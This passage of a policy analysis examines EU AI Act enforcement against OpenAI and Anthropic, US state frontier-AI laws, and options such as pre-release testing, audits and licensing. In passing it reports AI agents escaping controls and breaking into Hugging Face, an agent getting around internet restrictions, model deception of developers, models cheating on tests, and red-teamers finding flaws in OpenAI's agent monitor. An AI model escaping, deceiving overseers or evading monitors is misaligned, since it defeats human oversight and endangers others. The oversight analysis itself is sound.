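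The next questions were more specific. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic again on Friday 6 November, while it was still analysing the answers to its first requests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that she wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe. The Commission asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

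Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents to the office, as the AI Act requires. But she admitted that the office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that other developers had also had incidents.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. The Act requires reports only of serious incidents, and a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed. But the office relies heavily on companies to report problems, and if a newspaper can find an incident first, the office will often start asking questions late.

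The question about Europe may also help the Commission build a legal case. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still being tested. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. To use that argument against a company, the Commission would need evidence of effects in the EU, which the company's answers could provide.

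On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI could expect EU investigations. Eastmoney's one-line report, *Anthropic与OpenAI因AI智能体逃逸问题面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), described the investigation as formal. If the Commission confirms this, then about four months after its powers began it will have moved from asking questions to opening a formal investigation. It would still have to set out preliminary findings and hear the companies' defence before it could fine them.

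### What have developers done differently?

The Commission says its rules are already working because they have forced AI companies to hand over information. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to give details, The New Indian Express reported, so outsiders cannot check how much the companies handed over or how useful it was. But the order of events supports the Commission's claim. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the office documents that it found inadequate. The office then used its legal power to demand information, and the companies that received requests answered. The power probably produced information that persuasion had not, though the companies might have sent more if the office had asked again.

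Commission officials say OpenAI and Anthropic also told them about the July incidents before they became public. According to Reuters, the officials said at the time that they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". The early notices were useful, but they do not by themselves change the models.

Training data summaries would be a better test of enforcement, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. OpenAI says it publishes them to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*. The duty to publish took effect for new models in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it, and many developers did little in that year. Some may have been relying on the extra time the law allows for older models. If most of the companies that received the copyright letters now publish proper summaries, the Commission's new power will be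 the obvious explanation. No one has published a count of how many companies do so since August.

The clearest change to a product is watermarking. Anthropic has announced that text from future Claude models will contain a hidden watermark to comply with the AI Act, and it plans to offer a tool that detects the mark. The Act's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August, require companies to build detectable traces into AI-generated text, audio, images and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add them, according to Soares.

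Anthropic gives the law as its reason, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone. Other companies have announced less specific steps. Google and Meta said in July that they would adopt and develop transparency and watermarking tools, and Microsoft has changed its internal governance and risk management. They may have other motives as well. Amy Worley, a data protection officer at the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, told Axios that watermarking can help a company defend itself in court.

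Watermarks help people recognise AI-written text, but they would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. There is much less evidence that enforcement has changed how developers handle dangerous abilities or control their agents. The European Commission says it has held technical talks with developers since August 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks, but it has not published an example of a company that changed a safeguard as a result. Its November questions suggest it still lacked a full account of what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed since the summer.

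Both companies paused some of their work in that period, but they publicly attributed the pauses mostly to accidents and their own tests. The prospect of questions from Brussels may have added to the pressure, but no public evidence separates its effect from that of the incidents.

### Does the office have enough people?

The AI Office has few staff for the number of companies it supervises, and reports of the total differ. Agence Europe put it at 140 in June, including 40 who worked on AI safety. A Commission official told Soares it was 145 in July, but The New Indian Express reported about 125 in October. The sources may have counted different groups, for example by including or excluding temporary staff, or people may have left.

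Only some of these people work on enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm use of the new powers, put the number at about 35, according to Soares. That is close to the 34 people the Commission official counted in the regulation and compliance team. The separate safety team has 38. Britain's AISI has about 100 staff and does not have to prepare fines or defend them in court.

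The office may get more staff, but not soon, because the 38 new posts the Commission has proposed still depend on the 2027 budget. An Associated Press report carried by WTOP on 31 July incorrectly said that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people. If the office filled all 38 posts and assigned the new staff to its compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people. The policy group Pour Demain has proposed a target of 160 for this work.

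The office can get technical help from the Scientific Panel and other outside experts. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, whose work will include model testing, according to the European Commission. But its own officials still have to read the companies' answers, protect their secrets and write decisions that hold up in court. Reviewing 30 companies' answers about copyright could take a team of 35 some time.

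Touzet therefore wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. Focusing on a few companies seems a sensible use of a small staff, which could examine two or three developers closely but hardly 30.

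Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, also thinks the office is much too small for the risks it faces. He told AFP that it needs political backing and operational independence as well as technical staff, The New Indian Express reported. More engineers would make little difference if the Commission's leaders did not want to confront an American company.

### Pressure from Washington

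In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the market power of large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. He also threatened retaliatory tariffs, according to Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*. The AI Act's enforcement powers took effect a few days later.

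The threat of a retaliatory tariff would give the Commission a reason not to fine a frontier developer, even with a strong legal case. European exporters in unrelated industries would bear much of the tariff's cost, and their governments would complain to Brussels. The EU also depends on American companies for software and cloud computing. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American firms, The New Indian Express reported. This is one unnamed person's view, but officials have little reason to invent a weakness in their own position.

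The Commission also wants the same companies to cooperate on other matters. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has proposed talks with the main frontier developers about pacing the technology's growth. European testers need access to new models, which can be difficult to get, as the long negotiations over Mythos showed. A large fine could make both the talks and the access harder to secure, although the possibility of a fine might also persuade a reluctant company to cooperate.

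So far, American pressure hasn't stopped the EU from enforcing its technology laws. The AI Office sent its first requests about a month after Trump's threats. On 3 December the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, for which it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission has yet to decide whether to fine a frontier developer, which would be a more serious step than questioning or accusing one.

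The politics may also be getting easier. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Trump can still threaten tariffs, and his party's defeat may not make him more tolerant of the EU. But American authorities are investigating some of the same companies, including the Federal Trade Commission and several US states whose inquiries Virkkunen mentioned in Lisbon. Washington would find it harder to call a European case about escaped agents an attack on American business while American officials were asking similar questions.

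### How long did the Digital Services Act take?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the best guide to how quickly the Commission might act under the AI Act. Virkkunen's officials enforce both laws, largely against big foreign technology companies. Under both, the Commission can request information from a company, open proceedings, accept promises from it and fine it based on its worldwide turnover.

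The Commission has supervised the largest platforms under the DSA since April 2023. By December 2026 it had opened more than a dozen proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. It fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

The Commission sent its first formal request under the DSA to X in October 2023 and issued the first DSA fine, also to X, about 26 months later, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would come around October 2028.

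Other DSA cases have been slower. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 but did not issue preliminary findings on scam advertisements until December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Meta rejected the findings and can now see the file and reply before the Commission decides.

Delays like these would be a bigger problem for AI models than for social networks. Facebook will probably still exist in similar form when the Commission finishes its case, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with a newer version after less than three months. If a case about a model took 26 months, the developer might stop selling that model long before the case ended. A fine could still discourage similar conduct, but it would come too late to protect people from the original model.

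The Commission defends its pace by saying that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than penalties. Meta's case gives this some support. On 30 November, Meta settled another part of the DSA investigation by agreeing to make it easier for users to report illegal content, and avoided a fine. The Commission also avoided a court case, but the settlement came more than two and a half years after the proceedings began.

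AI cases could move faster, because there are few frontier developers and most have signed a Code that describes good practice in some detail. The Commission can also order urgent measures before formal proceedings begin, if that power survives a legal challenge. But officials have never evaluated a frontier model under the Act, and no court has decided how far the Act covers testing. The first cases will have to settle such questions, which usually takes time.

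### Should the office talk first or act early?

The European Commission prefers to start with technical talks. Before August, it said it would continue these talks, and perhaps intensify them, once its powers began.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and may explain a problem more openly if they do not expect a fine. A small office can also settle more problems through talks than through litigation. If the Commission lost its first case because a court decided that the Act does not cover testing, its position would be weaker in every later dispute about an escaped agent.

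Campaigners worry that companies will learn to expect nothing worse than talks. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use them "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the system's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence".

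In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

The evidence since August favours the campaigners' argument about requests for information. The office had already tried talks, but more than 30 companies had still not satisfied it on copyright. OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents had also fallen short. Formal requests brought answers, with no reported breakdown in relations with the companies. This suggests the office can use its milder powers early and still keep talking to them.

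It is harder to say whether the office should already have imposed a fine. By early December it had had the power to fine for only four months, it was still reading the companies' answers, and it had not publicly established that anyone had broken the law. But if the Act's conditions were met, it could evaluate a model without accusing its developer of anything. An evaluation would give the office its own evidence about the model's risks and show whether American companies accept the Commission's right to inspect their models. Touzet's six months end at the start of February 2027.

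## What levers would give such a body real influence, and at what cost?

A testing body would gain the most influence if it had a legal right to examine models before release and developers had a duty to act on its findings. No law in Britain, the EU or the United States provides both. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed weaker laws, which mainly require frontier developers to publish documents and report accidents. A power to block releases would be much stronger, but it would need agreed safety standards that do not yet exist, and a small country that used it might lose access to the model.

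### What must developers disclose?

A right to information lets a body demand documents that a developer would rather keep private, as the European Commission did in August. The three states have a more limited version, in which the law lists in advance what each company must publish or file.

The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The texts are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)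 describes an emerging common state model.

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

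| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
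| Who receives quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | The new office | Emergency management agency |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing required to operate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these documents goes to an AI safety institute. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to the federal government, so CAISI could receive some, but neither state has to send them.

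The publication rules would have helped with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched weeks before its first safety document. Under California's law, a developer must publish its report by the time it deploys the model, and a model counts as deployed once other people can use it. Calling the model "experimental" would have made no difference. (Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro used enough computing power for the law to cover it is another matter.)

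The quarterly summaries could be more valuable, because they cover risks from models that companies use internally. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to such use. New York's office can also write rules that require further reports, without needing a new law.

### Which accidents count?

Mandatory incident reporting tells officials about incidents they might otherwise learn of from newspapers, as the AI Office sometimes did in 2026. But the three states define a reportable incident narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic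 risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No public account mentions injuries or damage that would trigger the law's other reporting provisions, so only the provision on deception could have required OpenAI to report the attack, and lawyers could argue about whether it applied. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the state must give its legislature anonymised totals.

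A duty to report near misses would catch far more. It would also produce many trivial reports, and someone would have to read them.

The penalties are low for companies of this size. New York's legislature originally passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the final version cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor had pressed for the reduction, and New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest". For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, and the EU could fine it 200 times as much. A public lawsuit by a state attorney general might worry a developer more than the fine, especially if it accused the company of lying about its safety work, which all three laws forbid.

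The federal government may also weaken or override these laws. President Trump has issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. California's law does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

### A right to test before release

A right to test would require a developer to give its model, including a version without safeguards, to a named body a set number of days before launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute has asked for such a power in Britain, and in November 2026 a committee of MPs listed its absence as a gap. The closest American equivalent, the framework under Trump's June order, is voluntary. The EU's right to evaluate a model probably begins only after release.

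Under the three state laws, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a company can give one to AISI or CAISI without having to publish its safety report at that point.

A right to test would have given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public, and would have made developers keep the promise that British ministers thought they had secured at Bletchley. It might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricted to American organisations.

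The main drawback is the time testing takes, both for developers waiting to launch and for testers. Anthropic alone launched new models in April and June 2026, and twice in September. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations by mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A body the size of AISI could not test them all in depth. It would therefore be better for the law to let the institute choose which models to test, because requiring a test of each one would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

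Testing also leaves the company free to ignore the result. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) similarly argues that review under the June order gives a government information about a model, but that accountability also needs standards and a way to check a company's conduct against them. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes and would like AI companies to join something similar, but its distinction also applies to tests required by law.

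### Evaluators who work inside the company

A tester who receives a finished model sees little of how the company trained it or what went wrong during training. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, could see both. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

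METR has had considerable access to both companies since then. It published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, also spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

That is the kind of work the pledges promised, but METR does not present any of it as a result of them. In March, six months before the pledge, METR (2026) had already reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic may have continued an existing practice. A three-week visit is also much less than a permanent place inside a company. In November, Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of one evaluator's published evidence, which suggests that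 outsiders are not free to disclose everything they see.

Embedded government testers could have helped with several of the year's accidents, which happened during testing or training, when no such tester was present. If one had been attacking OpenAI's controls over the summer, they might have found the weakness that let an agent get around its internet restrictions in September.

A company that invites evaluators can also choose them, limit what they see and end their visit. Governments could remove that control by placing their own staff in the companies, as American bank regulators have long done at the largest banks. These staff would need strong security clearance and enough technical skill to follow the work, and governments would have to compete for them with the companies they monitor.

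### Compulsory audits

Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, but it can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

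Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from transparency to verification. New York's lawmakers also considered audits but dropped them from the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The audits could partly solve a problem that campaigners have raised in Europe, where regulators rely heavily on what developers say about themselves. An auditor who can read internal records may discover that a company skipped a test it promised in its framework. But the auditor checks whether the company "substantially complied" with the law, which mostly means with its own framework, so a company whose framework allows a high level of risk can still pass. METR's March review went further by assessing Anthropic's evidence and argument about the risk itself.

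*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Andrew Ayobami, 2025) proposes a stricter system in which the government would accredit the auditors, review their reports, and could audit the riskiest models itself. This would cost public money but make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

### From findings to orders

A developer can receive a devastating test result and still do nothing. To prevent that, a law could tie particular findings to particular actions.

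In Ayobami's scheme, regulators would sort models into four levels by what they can do, using concrete examples instead of phrases such as "significant uplift" in Meta's framework. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would be at the third level, and its developer would have to reduce the risk to a medium level before deploying it. A developer that expected to reach the fourth level before its next round of tests would have to put stronger safeguards in place before continuing development.

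Ayobami cites the American stress tests for banks as a precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed their own tests of whether they could survive a recession. Afterwards the Federal Reserve set the scenarios, and banks ran them on their own models. A regulator with few AI specialists could likewise set the test and leave the developer to run it.

The three state laws contain a mild form of this duty, because a large developer must follow its own framework or face a fine. If the company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain risk, that promise becomes enforceable. But the company can rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could also legally include a clause that lets it match a competitor's lower standards.

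A duty to act would matter most for developers whose safeguards AISI could still break with basic, widely available techniques in 2025. It would have changed little at OpenAI, which fixed CAISI's most serious finding within a business day without being legally required to. The list of dangerous abilities would be difficult to keep up to date. California requires an annual review of its law's definitions, but the review can only recommend changes.

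The next step would be to let an agency stop a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues that AI is moving much faster than political institutions can respond. Anthropic had supported the transparency laws in all three states, but he now considers them insufficient. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified outsiders to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw any model that poses an unacceptable risk.

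In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later, with a third party's support.

A power to block releases could have given the American government an open procedure to use against Fable 5 in June, when it relied on disputed export rules and a private letter. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or OpenAI's training accident in September, because neither involved a release. It also would not help if a developer used a dangerous model only internally.

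Licensing is the strongest lever, because a developer needs the government's approval before it can proceed. Ayobami suggests requiring licences before deployment. China comes closest to this for chatbots, since companies must complete a security assessment and register a service before offering it to the public. However, Chinese officials focus mainly on political content.

New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains the company's addresses, main owners and contact details. This requirement resembles a licence, but the laws give officials no ground for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Anyone who wanted a real licensing system could build on this register, but would also need the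 federal government to change its position, since Trump's June order rules out mandatory federal licences.

Licensing would probably be hardest on companies without billions in revenue to absorb its cost. The $500 million threshold in the state laws is meant to spare them, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from higher compliance costs.

### How aircraft regulators can say no

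Amodei's model for a stronger agency is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner for commercial use until the FAA has certified its design, which gives the agency a veto that manufacturers accept.

Aircraft manufacturers know what they must prove because the FAA publishes its requirements. Under its guidance, a failure that could destroy an airliner is acceptable only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that figure and argue about whether they have reached it. The AI Act gives no comparable figure for systemic risk. Without one, a regulator with the power to block AI models would have to decide each case by judgment, and developers would challenge its decisions.

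A certified aircraft design also remains the same until the manufacturer asks to change it, so the evidence from testing stays relevant. AI developers change their models and safeguards all the time. If every change to a filter needed approval, OpenAI could not have fixed its agent in a day. An AI regulator would have to approve a range of changes in advance or concentrate on major new models. Certifying a new airliner takes years, far longer than a frontier model stays current.

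The third condition is that other countries generally trust the work. Aviation regulators recognise much of one another's certification, which spares manufacturers from repeating every test for each market. A regulator can still act alone when that trust fails. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China, Singapore, Australia and the EU all suspended flights before the FAA did.

The 737 MAX also shows how a regulator can become too dependent on the companies it supervises. The FAA lacks the staff to check everything and delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. It certified the aircraft with flight-control software that it did not fully understand, and two crashes killed 346 people. Congress later tightened the rules on delegation.

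AI regulators would face the same temptation, and more strongly, because almost everyone with experience of frontier models has worked for a developer or hopes to. Evaluators embedded at a developer might come to see problems as the developer does, and auditors might be lenient to keep next year's contract. Governments can reduce the risk by publishing findings, rotating staff and having a separate body investigate accidents. They can also fund regulators through charges set by law, which a developer cannot withhold over a decision it dislikes. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so their offices need not rely on a budget as small as CAISI's.

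### Buying power, lawsuits and markets

As large customers, governments could gain some leverage over developers without any testing powers by refusing to buy models that AISI or CAISI had not examined. This would need little new law and would reward the companies that cooperate. The leverage depends on how much the government buys, and a public service that already relies on one developer's model would find it hard to stop using it. Government purchasing can also weaken safety rules. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a federal agency could write a contract that overrides parts of the law.

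Liability works after the harm, by making a company pay the people it has injured. The New York and Illinois acts create no private right to sue, so they do not help victims directly, but an institute's findings could matter in an ordinary negligence case. BBB National Programs points out that courts and regulators often use voluntary standards to judge whether a company behaved reasonably. A developer that ignored a private warning from AISI about a flaw would have a poor defence if someone later exploited the flaw. That risk also gives developers a reason not to ask AISI for testing.

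A law can reward testing directly. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let developers that already have a suitable safety protocol meet its requirements by agreeing to follow the safety rules adopted under the part of the EU's AI Act that covers codes of practice, or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. A developer might then sign a testing agreement to save work elsewhere, which would give the testing body influence without any power to punish.

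Market access is a stronger lever than purchasing or liability, because a company that breaks the rules can lose its customers. Crowell & Moring notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which effectively means every major developer in the world. A Chinese or French company would have to file the same reports in New York as an American one. Few developers could give up all three states, though many could give up a single smaller country for a while.

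### Would compulsion end cooperation?

Institutes get some of their best information because developers choose to help them. Even a statute that requires a company to supply a model can hardly require its engineers to mention weaknesses that the testers haven't asked about. If the same institute could fine the company, the company's lawyers would want to approve every conversation between the engineers and the testers.

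The AI Office's experience since August suggests that requiring companies to answer questions does not by itself make them much less candid, but nobody knows how candid they would be after a fine.

Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The split between a new regulator and AISI that British MPs proposed in November could work similarly. AISI would have to pass on evidence of serious danger, but developers could show it ordinary flaws without expecting a fine.

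Voluntary cooperation is also least reliable when a company's finances depend on a launch. The body could hold a legal right in reserve and use it if cooperation failed.

### Are the tests good enough for a veto?

Current tests can miss dangerous models and condemn safe ones, because the results depend on the testers' set-up and models sometimes cheat.

This matters for a power to block models, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose developers release 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and the regulator's test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and miss 2 dangerous models. If every flagged model were automatically banned, about 70% of the banned models would be safe.

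That might still be worthwhile if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people and each ban lasted two weeks, but year-long bans would be much harder to defend. A sensible law would briefly delay the 27 models flagged by the first test, examine them more closely, and impose a longer ban only on those that failed again. It could also require the developer to show that its safeguards work, as in aircraft certification.

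A regulator needs less scientific certainty to block a release for a procedural reason, such as a refusal to provide the model or a missing report. Blocking on these grounds would catch a developer that avoided the tests, but not one whose dangerous model passed them.

### A country that insists on testing

Imagine that Norvania, a country of 30 million people, requires testing before release. Developers must give its institute each major model 21 days before launching it there, or face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Calder, an American developer, earns $40 billion a year, 2% of it in Norvania. Just before a launch, the US government tells Calder not to share its new model with foreign testers until an American review is complete.

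Calder could share the model anyway to satisfy Norvania, but that would anger its own government, which can do it far more damage than Norvania can. If Washington's instruction were an export order, sharing the model would also break American law. Even if the instruction were only a request, Calder would probably not take the risk after seeing what happened to Anthropic in June.

It could instead launch in Norvania without the test and risk a fine of up to $1.2 billion. That is more than the $800 million it earns there in a year, so this makes little sense either. (An export order would probably forbid the launch as well.)

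Calder's cheapest choice is to launch elsewhere and wait to launch in Norvania. If the American review and the Norvanian test together took eight weeks, Calder would lose at most about $123 million in sales, and less if its Norvanian customers kept paying for the old model.

The law keeps untested models off sale in Norvania, but the rest of the world gets the model before Norvania's institute has examined it. Norvania's hospitals and banks must wait for a tool that could help them find flaws in their software, while criminals abroad may already be using it against them. If Washington never gave permission, Norvania would have to change its law, go without the model, or accept American test results in place of its own.

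Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called this kind of dependence "a question of democratic power" in October, ITPro reported. A testing law alone would not end that dependence, and Norvania would have more influence with partners. If countries that provided 25% of Calder's revenue had the same rule, an eight-week delay would put about $1.5 billion of sales at risk, giving Calder a strong reason to ask Washington for a quicker review. The partners could share one set of tests, as aircraft regulators share certification work, so that Calder would not have to deal with a dozen institutes. But they would have to stay united, because Calder could offer early access to any country willing to drop the rule.
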